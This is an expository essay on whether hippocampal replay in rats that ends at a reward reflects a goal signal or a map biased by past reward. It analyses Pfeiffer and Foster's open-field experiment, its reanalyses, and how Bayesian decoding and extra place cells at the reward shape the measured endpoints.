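# Does hippocampal replay that ends at a reward show a goal, or a biased map?

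## Place cells, replay and two readings of a path that ends at a reward

People and other mammals need the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, to form new memories of events and places. In rats, many of its principal neurons fire mainly when the animal is in one region of a space. Neuroscientists call such a neuron a place cell and the region its place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky first reported place cells in 1971. Different cells have different fields, so researchers can use the firing of a hundred or more to locate a rat to within about fifteen centimetres. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, argue that the cells form a cognitive map, which represents places, the directions and distances between them, and what the animal found at each place.

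Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, used a straight track with ten wells in a row, with water at the two end wells and at one well in the middle. As a rat runs along the track from left to right, its place cells fire in the order of their fields. When it stops at the end to drink, some of the same cells fire again in sequence, within about a tenth of a second, which is called replay. An experimenter who knows the fields can use a statistical procedure, the decoder, to turn those spikes back into positions that trace a path along the track. The last decoded position is the endpoint.

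Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast hippocampal activity that accompany slow-wave sleep and quiet pauses such as grooming or drinking. Ripples last 50 to 100 milliseconds and have a frequency of 150 to 300 Hz, according to Pfeiffer's (2018) review, *The content of hippocampal “replay”*. However, in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) searched for smoothly moving decoded paths without requiring a ripple, and about a fifth of the replays they found had neither a ripple nor a burst of spiking across the recorded cells.

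The name "replay" is a little misleading, because the animal may never have run the path. Pfeiffer's review describes an experiment in which rats always went from the central arm of a maze into the left or the right arm, yet some sequences ran directly from the left arm to the right. Decoded positions also advance along the path at a fairly constant speed, 15 to 20 times the rat's average pace, even when the rat moved slowly.

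Replay can keep the order in which the cells fired during running (forward replay) or invert it (reverse replay). On a track, many place cells fire in only one running direction, so an experimenter can tell a reverse replay of the outward run from a forward replay of the run home. Both kinds occur while the animal is awake, but forward replay predominates in sleep. Awake forward replay tends to come just before the rat sets off, and larger rewards increase reverse replay but not forward replay. Pfeiffer takes this as a hint that forward replay retrieves a route and reverse replay strengthens the memory of one. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) argues that separate processes aren't needed, and derives both orders from the same associations between remembered items and their contexts.

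Awake replay also tends to begin at the animal's current position, a pattern called initiation bias. When the rat is standing at the reward, the replayed path usually starts there, so the informative events for counting endpoints are those that begin elsewhere. There are exceptions to this bias, since rats pausing in one environment sometimes replay paths through another they explored earlier.

While the rat moves, place cells produce a different, shorter kind of sequence called the theta sweep. Theta is a hippocampal rhythm of 6 to 12 cycles per second. Within one cycle, the decoded position typically moves from the rat's location, or just behind it, to somewhere ahead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* that sweeps can also point towards a remembered goal when the rat is heading elsewhere. Sweeps may affect later replay,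 because cells that fire close together in a sweep may strengthen their connections, and replay may follow those connections.

### The two readings

Many replays end where the animal has found reward. In an open-field experiment that Pfeiffer and David Foster published in 2013, this happened even though the rewarded well changed every day. There are two possible explanations.

One reading is that the brain contains a goal signal, meaning neural activity that specifies the current target, can change while the spatial map stays the same, and steers replay sequences towards that target. All three conditions are needed. A neuron that fires faster whenever water is near might only be responding to a familiar place, and activity that represents the target but does not influence replay would not explain where replay ends.

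The alternative is biased sampling. The hippocampus produces sequences from a learned map, and past reward has left that map with more cells, stronger links or stronger memories at the rewarded place. No separate activity specifies the target during replay. The sequence ends at the reward because of the map's structure, just as a marble released anywhere in a dish comes to rest at the lowest point because of the dish's shape.

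Pfeiffer's review sketches a mechanism for each reading. Recordings from bats had shown hippocampal neurons that encode the distance and direction to a goal, so the hippocampus might hold a second map of relations to important places and align it with the spatial map whenever a new goal appears. Alternatively, connections between place cells might grow stronger towards the reward, and activity that starts at the rat's position would then tend to follow that gradient to the reward. Neither mechanism requires the rat to recall anything consciously, and the review leaves open whether it does.

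### Replay as a sampling process

It helps to treat each replay as one sample from the many paths the network could have produced. This idea is central to *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that the hippocampus represents hidden causes of sensory input, such as the animal's location, and can generate new sequences from that representation. A sampling process needs a starting place, a rule for choosing the next place and a rule for stopping. The experimenter then adds a method for reading out the resulting path.

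Write p(x₁) for the probability of starting at place x₁, T(x′ | x) for the probability of going next to x′ from x, and h(x) for the probability of stopping at x. A path through n places then has probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × [1 − h(x₁)] T(x₂ | x₁) × … × [1 − h(xₙ₋₁)] T(xₙ | xₙ₋₁) × h(xₙ).

The share of replays that end at the reward is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that finish there. Under biased sampling, p, T and h depend on the learned map and the animal's current location. Under a goal signal, at least one of them, most naturally T, also depends on the current target, g, which can change while the map stays the same.

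Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, built a simulated learner with each of these parts explicit. Awake replay starts at the learner's present position. Sleep replay starts from a stored experience, which the model picks at random in proportion to its experience strength. This weight grows with reward and with how often the experience occurred. To choose the next item, the model combines experience strength with closeness to the item just replayed, and it temporarily suppresses places it has just visited. (Because of this suppression, the next step depends on more than the present place, so the formula above is a simplification.) Replay stops when every remaining candidate scores below a fixed threshold, and no variable in the model specifies where the sequence should end.

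The rule for the next place can produce a determined-looking path without any target. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, describe the replayed position z on a track by

dz = λ dt + σ dW,

where λ is a steady drift, σ sets the size of the random jitter and dW is the random increment. After time t the average squared distance from the start is λ²t² + σ²t. A pure random walk has λ = 0, so only the term proportional to t remains. In recordings from rats on a linear track Wu and Wei found growth with t², the mark of substantial drift. But a constant λ contains no destination. It makes a path keep going the way it is going, past a reward as readily as up to one. Straightness is therefore poor evidence for a goal signal, and Diekmann and colleagues got paths close to random walks simply by letting their model replay an evenly explored open space without rewards.

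A replay sequence may end at the reward because something stops it there or because the event runs out of time. Replaying a ten-metre path takes over half a second, which is longer than a typical ripple, and rats replay paths of that length across several ripples in a row. On the ten-well track, Golipour and colleagues found that sequences before a run to the middle well mostly covered the stretch up to that well, with a sharp drop beyond it. Either a bias in T or a higher h at the well could produce that pattern.

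In Wu and Wei's model, the position moves by one rule, and each cell then emits spikes at a rate set by its place field. The experimenter sees only the spikes and has to infer the position from them, so anything that distorts the inference will appear as a feature of replay even if the underlying sequence lacks it.

### Four places where a preference for the reward can enter

The most obvious way the map could be biased is in the number of cells. If more place fields lie around the reward than around comparable spots, which is called over-representation, activity may reach that region more easily, and the decoder receives more spikes from it. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026), a model of the hippocampus and its main cortical input, produces over-representation from input cells that fire just before and just after a reward. Whether real animals show it depends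 on the task. O'Keefe and Krupic list a ring-shaped water maze in which the goal had twice as many fields as other places, but also several experiments with no excess. Over-representation also isn't necessary for ripples to represent a goal. Pfeiffer (2022), in *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, returned to rats whose goal well changed daily and found that ripples quickly came to represent the new well, although place fields did not gather there.

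That result rules out one source of biased sampling but not the others. Links between places can be biased towards the reward even when place fields cover the arena evenly, as in the gradient from Pfeiffer's earlier review. The bias is then in T, and it can affect a path even if the animal has never made a rewarded trip from that path's starting point.

The selection of memories is a third way that replay can come to end at rewards. In the model of Diekmann and colleagues, reward strengthens an experience, so replay selects rewarded experiences more often, both as starting points in sleep and as the next item at any time. Replay would still end at rewards more often even if the links between experiences were unbiased, because reward affects which experiences are retrieved.

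The remaining possibility is that the goal enters through a separate signal. Yu and colleagues simulate theta sweeps in a network with cells for direction and cells for place. When they add an input that points towards the goal, the sweeps go towards the goal whichever way the simulated rat is moving. Without that input, the sweeps alternate left and right of the direction of movement. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) models replay in a related way, with a simulated agent that stands still while it runs through paths it could go on to take.

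### Changing the target without the map, and the map without the target

Counting endpoints in a settled task cannot show whether replay reflects a goal or a biased map. Suppose the wells on the track are numbered 1 to 10, with the middle reward at 7 and the rat at 1, and each replayed step goes one well towards 7 with probability two thirds and one well back with probability one third. A biased map whose links are twice as strong in the direction of 7 would give those odds. An unbiased map would give the same odds if a goal input doubled the weight of whichever step leads towards the current target. Both networks would produce the same paths in the same proportions.

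The two readings make different predictions if the water moves to well 4 while the links stay the same. Under biased sampling, the links still favour well 7, so sequences should keep running past well 4 towards 7 until the map has been relearned. Under a goal signal, the target input moves with the water, so sequences should start to end at well 4 even though place fields and links have not changed.

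Golipour and colleagues came close to this experiment. They changed the middle well for one block of trials and then changed it back. Most cells with a clear spatial preference kept their fields, and a decoder trained on all blocks together located the rat as accurately as decoders trained on each block alone, with errors of 12.6 and 12.7 cm. Yet before runs, sequences became denser near the new well, then sparser there once the old well returned. A goal signal predicts this pattern, but the result doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, about 40 per cent of the cells with stable fields changed how strongly they fired when the goal changed, so whether the map stayed the same depends on whether it includes firing rates or only the locations of fields. Second, relearning can be fast, as reverse replay can appear after a single lap on a new track. A shift within a trial or two could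 therefore be a new goal acting on an old map or a very quick revision of the map.

The opposite manipulation keeps the water at well 7 while the rat makes many extra unrewarded trips to well 3. If those trips strengthen the links or memories around well 3, biased sampling predicts that more replays will end there. With a strong goal signal, replays should still end at well 7. Adding barriers also changes the map, but it separates the two readings less clearly. A goal signal should produce a detour to the same well, but so would a biased map whose links do not cross walls, and the learning model from Diekmann and colleagues takes walls into account when measuring how close places are.

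### Why both can be partly true

A goal signal has to act through a map, because a replayed sequence needs links to follow towards the target. The goal signal and a bias in the map can also combine in a single step. Suppose a replay has reached a point midway between an old reward and another well. The map's links favour the old side by 1.5 to 1, and a goal input doubles the weight of steps towards the current target. While the old well is the target, three in four steps go towards it. When the other well becomes the target, the odds are 1.5 to 2, so 43 per cent of steps still go towards the old one. Replay endpoints would therefore shift towards the new target, but some would stay at the old well. An experimenter who reported only the shift would infer a goal signal, while reporting only the endpoints that stayed would suggest a biased map.

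Some findings fit both accounts. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) reports that replay in rats developed a tendency to end at the reward over correct trials but not over error trials. The target signal may have been absent on error trials, or the memory of the rewarded place may have been weaker, making replay sampled from memory less likely to end there. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that manipulates the signal or the memory alone.

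The two can also act at different times. Yu and colleagues suggest that goal-directed sweeps during movement strengthen connections between neighbouring place cells, and that later replay joins those connected stretches into longer paths towards the goal. On that account, a goal signal shapes the map while the rat runs. Replay during a later pause could then be biased sampling in the strict sense, with no target signal active at that moment, but its endpoints would still result from a goal signal that was active minutes earlier.

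## Replay to a goal that moved every day

The best-known evidence that replay can lead to a remembered goal comes from Pfeiffer and Foster's *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013). Four rats searched for chocolate milk in a square arena 2 metres across, with 36 identical wells in its floor. One well, called HOME, supplied milk repeatedly during a session. The other 35 were RANDOM wells, and the rat could not know which of them would hold milk next.

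Each session began with milk only in the HOME well. Once the rat had drunk it, the experimenter silently filled one RANDOM well through a tube under the floor, and refilled HOME only after the rat had found and emptied that well. Each trial was a search for the RANDOM well followed by a return to HOME. The rats made the returns faster and by shorter paths than the searches, although the distance between the two wells was the same both ways, so they evidently remembered HOME and could not smell which well was full. Pfeiffer reanalysed the recordings in 2022 and found that searching rats crossed HOME no more often than any other well, so they also understood the alternation.

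HOME moved every day to a well that had never been HOME, so the rat had to learn a new goal in an arena it had known for weeks. No RANDOM well repeated during the first 19 trials, so every return to HOME in that period started from a different well.

### Where the replayed paths ended

Over two consecutive days, Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 active cells per session. They searched for bursts of spiking that occurred while the rat was moving at less than 5 cm per second, decoded a position every 5 milliseconds, and kept the longest stretch in which successive positions lay less than 20 cm apart. A stretch counted as a trajectory event if it had at least ten steps and its two ends lay at least 40 cm apart. Between 25 and 44 per cent of the bursts in a session met these criteria, which gave 144 to 373 trajectory events per session and 2,028 in all. The events lasted about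 a tenth of a second on average, and their paths were 40 to 199 cm long. Shuffling the cells' identities or shifting their place fields almost always destroyed the paths.

Pfeiffer and Foster then separated events that occurred while the rat was at HOME ("home-events") from those that occurred while it was anywhere else ("away-events"). Home-events contain HOME whatever the rat's target is, because of initiation bias. They can also hardly end there, because the two ends of a path had to be 40 cm apart and each well's region was a square about 33 cm wide. The away-events are therefore the informative ones.

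HOME collected more away-event endpoints than any other well on both days. Pfeiffer and Foster assessed the excess with Grubbs' test, which measures how far the largest value in a sample lies from the rest:

G = (x_max − x̄) / s,

where x_max is the number of endpoints at HOME, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation over all the wells. The result was P = 0.0007 on the first day and P = 0.0006 on the second. The test pools events from all four rats, so it does not show that each rat had the effect. It also doesn't give the share of replays that ended at HOME.

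When HOME moved overnight, the excess moved with it. A bias built up in the map over weeks of training could not explain this, since no well was HOME for more than a day. If the map was biased, the bias must have formed within the session and faded by the next day. The rats' behaviour fits this pattern, as they visited the previous day's HOME no more often than chance. Such fast fading is plausible, because in *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, the bias towards ending at the reward was absent from trials run after a five-minute delay.

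### What the controls exclude

A rat spends a lot of time at a well that gives it milk, and replay might favour the places where it has spent the most time. To check this, Pfeiffer and Foster compared HOME with the wells where the rat had spent longer in total. Away-events still represented HOME much more strongly (P = 0.003 on the first day and far smaller on the second). Among the other wells, representation did not differ between those where the rat had spent more time than at HOME and those where it had spent less, so time alone had no detectable influence. The distribution of place fields did not explain the stronger representation of HOME either.

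Replay might instead favour whichever place most recently gave a reward. When the rat arrives at HOME, that place is the previous RANDOM well. Pfeiffer and Foster rotated and scaled every home-event so that the previous RANDOM well always lay at the same point relative to the rat, and did the same for away-events and HOME. Home-events represented the previous RANDOM well far less than away-events represented HOME, which rules out a simple preference for the latest reward.

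However, neuronal fatigue might also explain the weak content at the previous RANDOM well. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for three seconds after a rat stops, replay avoids the path the rat has just run. They reproduced this in a model in which recently active neurons are fatigued. A rat at HOME has usually come fairly directly from the previous RANDOM well, so a replay leading back there would retrace its steps. A rat at a RANDOM well has usually wandered there, without having just run much of the straight path to HOME. Fatigue would therefore suppress the first kind of replay and spare the second, even if replay carried no signal about what the rat wants. Pfeiffer and Foster did see home-events pointing away from the path the rat had just run, and suggested that this was because going back to the previous RANDOM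 well was never correct. Sorting the home-events by time since the rat stopped would help to decide between the two explanations, because Mallory and colleagues found that replay of past experience becomes predominant later in a stop. Fatigue cannot explain the endpoint result, because it gives no reason for away-events to end at HOME instead of some other place the rat has not just visited.

HOME remained over-represented in away-events when Pfeiffer and Foster analysed only the first 19 trials, in which the rat had not yet returned to HOME from that trial's RANDOM well in the session. These replays therefore could not have been playback of a complete remembered route, but they could have been assembled from pieces of earlier routes. By the tenth trial the rat had returned to HOME from nine different wells and had crossed much of the arena on the way. If each return strengthened the links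 along its path, a replay starting at a new well would soon reach one of those paths and follow it to HOME.

### Before the rat went somewhere else

The most interesting control for the goal-signal reading is the set of away-events after which the rat did not go to HOME. These events represented HOME less than events before runs to HOME did (P = 0.0096), and their replayed paths matched where the rat went. Pfeiffer and Foster drew rings around the rat at 2 cm intervals and measured the angle between the points where the replayed path and the rat's later path crossed each ring. In away-events, the replayed path was much closer to the rat's future path than to its past path. The rats did not tend to face HOME during these events, so head direction alone does not explain the replayed paths.

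The difference naturally suggests that the target changed from one pause to the next while the map stayed the same, as a goal signal should allow. A fixed map could also produce this difference if the rat tends to follow its replays. For example, suppose that 40 per cent of away-events lead to HOME throughout the session, and that the rat goes to HOME nine times in ten after such an event and six times in ten after any other. Half of the events before runs to HOME would then lead there, compared with one in seven before runs elsewhere, so replay would predict the rat's choice even though what drives the replay had not changed.

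Pfeiffer's description of these trials is compatible with that possibility. In *Hippocampal Replay* (2021), a Simons Foundation article on whether replay serves memory or planning, he said that a rat that should return to HOME is more likely to follow a replay that goes elsewhere, but that the data cannot show causality. Loren Frank, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, suggested in the same article that replay on such trials may reactivate some earlier goal, and that its function is to update the map. He called this a working hypothesis, and it draws on another task in which his group found that replay favoured former goals. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent experiments, found "only marginal evidence" that awake replay supports decisions as the animal makes them.

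A reanalysis of the same recordings confirmed part of the match with future behaviour. Pfeiffer and Foster had included only events with fairly long, smooth paths. Krause and Drugowitsch (2022), in *A large majority of awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples feature spatial trajectories*, instead compared five statistical models of how the decoded position might move during each ripple, and included every ripple that a continuous path fitted best. Away-events still predicted the rat's future path, but home-events, which also traced shorter paths, no longer did.

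Krause and Drugowitsch take this to mean that replay before a directed run resembles the full route ahead, while replay before a random search covers shorter possible routes. That fits a goal signal that is present for returns and absent for searches, but it also fits a map whose links are biased towards HOME. Such links would steer paths that start at a RANDOM well towards HOME. Paths that start at HOME are already where the links lead, so they would have no preferred direction and might well be shorter.

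### Twenty rewards against one

None of these controls removes the most basic difference between HOME and the other wells, which is how often they gave a reward. HOME held milk at the start of the session and again in every trial, so by the end of trial 19 it had rewarded the rat 20 times. Nineteen RANDOM wells had each rewarded the rat once, and the remaining 16 wells never had. Matching wells for time spent does not match them for reward, because a rat can spend time at an unrewarded well.

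A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Give every well a weight of 1, add 1 for each reward, and let the probability that a replay ends at a well be proportional to its weight. After n trials, HOME's share of the endpoints is

(n + 2) / (2n + 37).

After 19 trials, HOME's share is 21/75, or 28 per cent. Each RANDOM well that has given milk gets 2.7 per cent and each unused well 1.3 per cent. HOME would be a clear outlier even though this scheme contains no variable for the current target. Replay would also represent the previous RANDOM well only weakly, since its single reward gives it the same weight as every other RANDOM well that has given milk. The weights are invented, but experience strength also rises with reward in the model of Diekmann and colleagues.

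The rat also made more purposeful runs to HOME than to any RANDOM well. It ran to HOME from a different direction on each trial, but found each RANDOM well once, by searching. Repeated running towards HOME could therefore produce a bias even if reward itself had no effect on the links.

More data from the same task would not solve the problem, because the rat learns that HOME is the goal from the same rewards that might bias its map. Within a session, the rat's knowledge of the goal and HOME's reward count therefore rise together. The early trials could help somewhat, because HOME has been rewarded only a few more times than other locations by then, and the rat's behaviour shows how quickly it learns where to go.

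### The order in which behaviour and replay changed

In his 2022 reanalysis, Pfeiffer analysed the same eight sessions trial by trial. The rats' return paths became shorter until trial 6 and then levelled off. Pfeiffer therefore compared trials 1 to 4, when the rats were still learning, with trials 8 to 11, when they performed best. He counted a ripple as a coherent replay if it had at least 15 successive decoded positions with steps of less than 30 cm between them, the path covered more than 40 cm from start to end, and shuffled data rarely did as well. He left out the well where the rat was standing, and averaged over four consecutive trials because each trial contained few events.

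Coherent replays had almost no HOME content during trials 1 to 4. It appeared abruptly from trials 7 and 8, after performance had levelled off, and then persisted. In ripples where the decoded position jumped about instead of tracing a smooth path, HOME content rose within the first few trials and later declined. Across both kinds of ripple, HOME appeared in 10 of the 37 that occurred away from it in trials 1 to 4 (27 per cent), and in 16 of 72 in trials 8 to 11 (22 per cent). The overall share barely changed, but the later ripples were more likely to trace a smooth path to HOME.

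This order makes it unlikely that coherent replay taught the rats the way to HOME. The early, incoherent ripples are better candidates, because rats returned sooner after a ripple that contained HOME than after one that did not. In Pfeiffer's follow-up tests, this difference was significant only in trials 1 to 4. But that comparison rests on only ten ripples with HOME content. The rats were also improving from trial to trial, so their growing memory of the place might have produced both the HOME content and the quick returns.

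The delay is hard to explain if replay shows a goal. By trial 6 the rats were returning to HOME as efficiently as they ever would, so some part of the brain must have encoded its location. The hippocampus could also already produce coherent paths, because the percentage of ripples that contained one did not change with learning. If a goal signal had been directing those paths, they should have led to HOME by then. A goal signal could still be involved if it reached the hippocampus late, or if it could not guide a path until the links towards HOME had grown stronger. In the second case, the endpoint would depend partly on recent changes in the map.

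Biased sampling explains the delay better, though not in its simplest form. In the weighting scheme above, HOME's share of endpoints would already be 12 per cent after three trials and would rise smoothly to 18 per cent after seven, so the scheme doesn't explain the near-absence or the abrupt start. Gradually strengthening the links between places could make complete paths appear suddenly, because a path must follow many links to reach HOME. If a path needs ten correct steps and each is correct with probability 0.7, it reaches HOME about 3 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.9, it does so 35 per cent of the time. This would also fit the early, incoherent ripples if the memory of HOME strengthened before the links leading there.

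Pfeiffer's interpretation combines fast and slow changes. He regards the early HOME content as evidence against past reward sites entering ripples gradually, and suggests that the later, coherent replay requires changes in the connections between cells. On balance, the timing favours learned links as the cause of the coherent paths to HOME. The argument isn't decisive, because a slowly growing goal input could produce the same steep rise, but that input would have to be weak when the rat already knew where to go.

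The trial-by-trial result also weakens the comparison between runs to HOME and runs elsewhere. Pfeiffer and Foster pooled whole sessions for that comparison. If rats ran elsewhere more often in the early trials, while they were still learning, many of the events before those runs came from a period when coherent replay hardly contained HOME. HOME content would then be lower before those runs even if it did not depend on the rat's current target. Repeating the comparison with only trials from the eighth onwards would remove this problem.

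### How firm the time course is

Pfeiffer averaged over four trials, which is longer than the gap between the levelling-off at trial 6 and the appearance of HOME at trials 7 and 8, so the two changes could have been closer to simultaneous. The near-absence of HOME from coherent replay in trials 1 to 4 is more secure because it doesn't depend on knowing exactly when the change happened, though it also rests on few events.

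The division between coherent and incoherent ripples is also less clear than it sounds. Krause and Drugowitsch found that about 90 per cent of the ripples in these recordings contained a continuous path, compared with about 23 per cent under the conventional criteria. Some ripples had failed those criteria only because their start and end were too close together. A short path near HOME, decoded while the rat was across the arena, would count in Pfeiffer's analysis as HOME content without a path. Wu and Wei note a related problem, that methods of this kind tend to accept fast events even when they are less coherent. The apparent change from jumps to paths in Pfeiffer's analysis might therefore be partly a change from short paths to longer ones. That change would still need explaining, and one possible explanation is that links strengthen outwards from HOME.

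The 2013 paper and the 2022 reanalysis aren't independent evidence because both use the same four rats and eight sessions, as do Krause and Drugowitsch. If HOME content in these rats was unusual, all three analyses would reflect that. Analyses of the same recordings can still disagree. Pfeiffer found no theta sweeps directed at HOME in them, but Yu and colleagues did.

Yu and colleagues also tested the basic finding in five other rats on the Honeycomb maze. On this maze the rat reaches an unmarked goal platform through a series of choices between neighbouring platforms, so it often cannot take a direct route. The 537 candidate replays that occurred at least 50 cm from the goal tended to point towards it, regardless of which way the rat was facing, and came closer to it in their second half. Rats therefore produce goal-directed replay outside the original experiment, even when they have not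 run straight to the goal. But the goal platform stayed the same throughout each session, so it too had been rewarded repeatedly, unlike the other platforms.

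## How spikes become an endpoint, and what extra cells at the reward do to it

To calculate where a replay ended, such as at HOME, researchers have to decide when the replay took place, where each cell's field lies, which position best explains a handful of spikes, and which series of positions counts as a path. Extra place cells at the reward could bias this calculation so that it places endpoints there too often, or they could change what the hippocampus actually does during a ripple.

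### From electrodes to a map

In the open-field recordings, each rat carried 40 tetrodes, which are bundles of four fine wires, aimed at hippocampal region CA1. A spike from one cell reaches the four wires at slightly different strengths, so an experimenter can tell the spikes of neighbouring cells apart. The wires also pick up the summed electrical activity of the surrounding tissue, which is where ripples appear.

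To find ripples, Pfeiffer kept only the part of this summed signal between 150 and 250 Hz, measured its strength from moment to moment, and averaged the result over the tetrodes. A ripple was any peak more than three standard deviations above the mean while the rat was moving at less than 5 cm per second. Each ripple started and ended where the strength crossed the mean. This kind of analysis excludes replays without a ripple, which Widloski and Foster found to be fairly common.

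The place fields come from a different part of the recording, when the rat was moving faster than 5 cm per second. Pfeiffer split the arena into squares 2 cm wide, divided each cell's spike count in each square by the time the rat had spent there, and smoothed the result. Dividing by time matters because a rat lingers at a well that gives it milk, so a raw spike count would make every cell look more active there.

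Leaving the pauses out of the map matters even more. Ripples often occur while the rat is drinking, and they activate cells whose fields lie elsewhere in the arena. If those spikes counted towards the map, each of these cells would seem to have a second field at the reward. Replay would then produce an apparent over-representation of the reward, which the experimenter might cite as the cause of the replay.

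### The decoding formula

The decoder combines these fields with the spikes from a short window, 20 milliseconds in Pfeiffer's analysis, and calculates how probable each square of the arena is. The standard formula is

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)).

Here x is a position, nᵢ is the number of spikes cell i fired in the window, and n is the list of all these counts. The window lasts τ, and fᵢ(x) is the rate at which cell i fires when the animal runs through x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The decoder computes the right-hand side for every square, then scales the results to add up to 1.

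P(x) is the prior, the probability that the decoder assigns to x before using any spikes. A flat prior gives every square the same probability. A prior based on where the rat spent its time would already favour the reward, so it would be a poor choice for a study of endpoints.

The other two terms come from the assumption that cells fire independently, each with random (Poisson) spike times at its usual rate for that place. Cell i should then fire τfᵢ(x) spikes in the window on average, and the probability that it fires exactly nᵢ is

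(τfᵢ(x))^nᵢ × exp(−τfᵢ(x)) / nᵢ!.

Multiplying this over all the cells and dropping the factors that are the same for every position gives the formula. The product term raises the probability of positions where the cells that fired usually fire fast. The exponential term lowers the probability of positions where many cells usually fire, because the decoder predicts many spikes there and each silent cell is a small piece of evidence against that position.

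### Why extra cells need not mislead the decoder

The exponential term protects the decoder against over-representation. Suppose a reward site, R, has two place cells and an ordinary site, A, has one. Each cell fires at 20 spikes per second in its own field and at 1 per second elsewhere. The summed rate is 41 per second at R and 22 at A, so in a 20-millisecond window the exponential term multiplies the odds of R against A by exp(−0.02 × 19), or 0.68.

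If no cell fires, the decoder therefore assigns R a lower probability than A. If the cell at A fires once, the odds are 29 to 1 for A. A single spike from one of the two cells at R gives odds of only 14 to 1 for R, because the decoder accounts for R having more chances to produce a stray spike.

A more general result holds for any number of cells. If the spikes really do follow the assumed rates, and the prior matches how often each place occurs, then averaging the decoder's output over all possible spike counts gives back the prior:

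Σₙ P(n) × P(x | n) = Σₙ P(x) × P(n | x) = P(x).

Adding cells at R makes the decoder more certain when the true position is R, but it doesn't increase how often the decoder outputs R on average.

This protection depends on cells firing at the same rates in ripples as during running. If every cell instead fires five times faster in ripples, the exponential term should be five times stronger, and one spike from a cell at R should give odds of only 3 to 1. A decoder that uses the running rates will still give 14 to 1, so it will be biased towards R. The bias is largest in windows with few spikes, because the product term usually determines the result when there are many.

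Even when the decoder is accurate, extra cells at R can produce extra endpoints there. If a ripple activated cells at random and ended with whichever cell fired last, two thirds of the events would end at R, because R has two of the three cells. This excess would be real, but it would reflect only the number of cells, and no part of the process would need to specify R as a target.

### From positions to a path

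Each window gives a map of probabilities, which Pfeiffer reduced to one point by taking the average position, weighted by probability. Pfeiffer then moved the window on by 5 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows share three quarters of their time and many of their spikes. This overlap makes the decoded positions change more smoothly than independent estimates would.

If the probability is split between two distant wells, the weighted average falls between them, where neither cell group has its fields. Near a wall, the average can only err inwards, so some endpoints that belong to edge wells are assigned to interior ones. Pfeiffer describes the goal as having eight neighbouring wells, which suggests that HOME was never at the edge. But a 6 by 6 grid has 16 interior wells, and the other 15 would gain endpoints in the same way, so this bias can't explain why HOME alone stood out.

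The criteria for a path, which limit the jumps and require a minimum distance from start to end, remove events that leap about or stay in one place. Random spikes will occasionally pass too. Pfeiffer estimated how often by scrambling the data in two ways: exchanging the place fields among the cells, and shifting each cell's field by a random amount in both directions. If n out of r scrambled versions of an event meet the criteria, its p-value is

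p = (n + 1) / (r + 1),

and an event counted as a replay if p was below 0.05 for both kinds of scrambling.

These tests show that an event traces a path, but not that its endpoint is at the reward more often than the map alone would produce. Exchanging fields among cells keeps the same set of fields, so any over-representation of the reward remains in the scrambled data, which would be a useful baseline for endpoints. If the last decoded position is at the reward as often in scrambled events as in real ones, the number of fields there is enough to explain the preference.

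Over-representation can also affect which events pass the selection criteria. A path that enters a region with few recorded cells produces few spikes there, so its last part may decode poorly and break the limit on jumps. The path then seems to end early, or the event is excluded. A path towards a well-covered reward is more likely to be decoded to its end. The sample of complete paths can therefore be biased even if the decoder is unbiased in every time window.

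The analyses also score the goal differently. Pfeiffer and Foster's 2013 result is based on path endpoints, which they assigned to the wells. The 2022 analysis counted a ripple as representing the goal if the decoded probability inside a 30 cm box around the goal well, summed over the event, exceeded 0.075. A path that crosses HOME and ends at the far wall counts under this rule.

### Do rewarded places have more place fields?

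Place cells often cluster around the reward on tracks where its location is fixed. In *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* (2025), mice with their heads held still ran on a 180 cm treadmill belt and received sugar water at the 50 cm mark. Place cells, about 90 per mouse, covered the whole belt but were denser around the reward. *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits* (2024), a review of studies that image the activity of many cells through a microscope, attributes this build-up mainly to selective stabilisation, in which cells with fields near a reward or landmark keep those fields and so accumulate. When experimenters moved the reward, some of the cells at the old site moved their fields to the new one, and more cells joined them later.

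The most relevant positive result comes from an experiment listed by O'Keefe and Krupic. Rats searched a board full of holes, several of which held hidden food, and had to learn new goals every day. After learning, up to 20 per cent of CA1 cells had fields at the current goals, roughly twice the share before learning. The experimenters counted these fields in a session without food, so the cells were not simply responding to eating. Leaving out spikes fired during ripples did not change the result.

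In a control experiment on the same board, visual cues marked the baited holes. The rats took similar paths, ate the same amount and spent a similar time at the food, but place fields did not gather there, so the build-up seems to have required the rats to remember the places. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* (2026) repeats the design with five rats, two hidden rewards and 40 trials a day, and single CA1 cells again reorganised their firing in relation to the goals.

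The reorganisation on the hole board occurred in CA1 but not in CA3, the neighbouring region that supplies much of CA1's input during ripples. If CA3 generates the replay sequence and its place fields are spread evenly, extra CA1 cells at the goal would add spikes when the sequence gets there but would have less influence on where it goes.

Pfeiffer looked for the same build-up in the open arena and did not find it. While the rat was moving, all the recorded cells together fired at 196.1 spikes per second around the goal well and 185.4 around the other wells, a 6 per cent difference that was not significant (P > 0.7). Cells that fired most at the goal had place fields of ordinary size, and their spikes carried no more information about position than those of other cells. Firing rates within place fields rose as the rats learned, but they rose just as much in cells with fields far from the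 goal.

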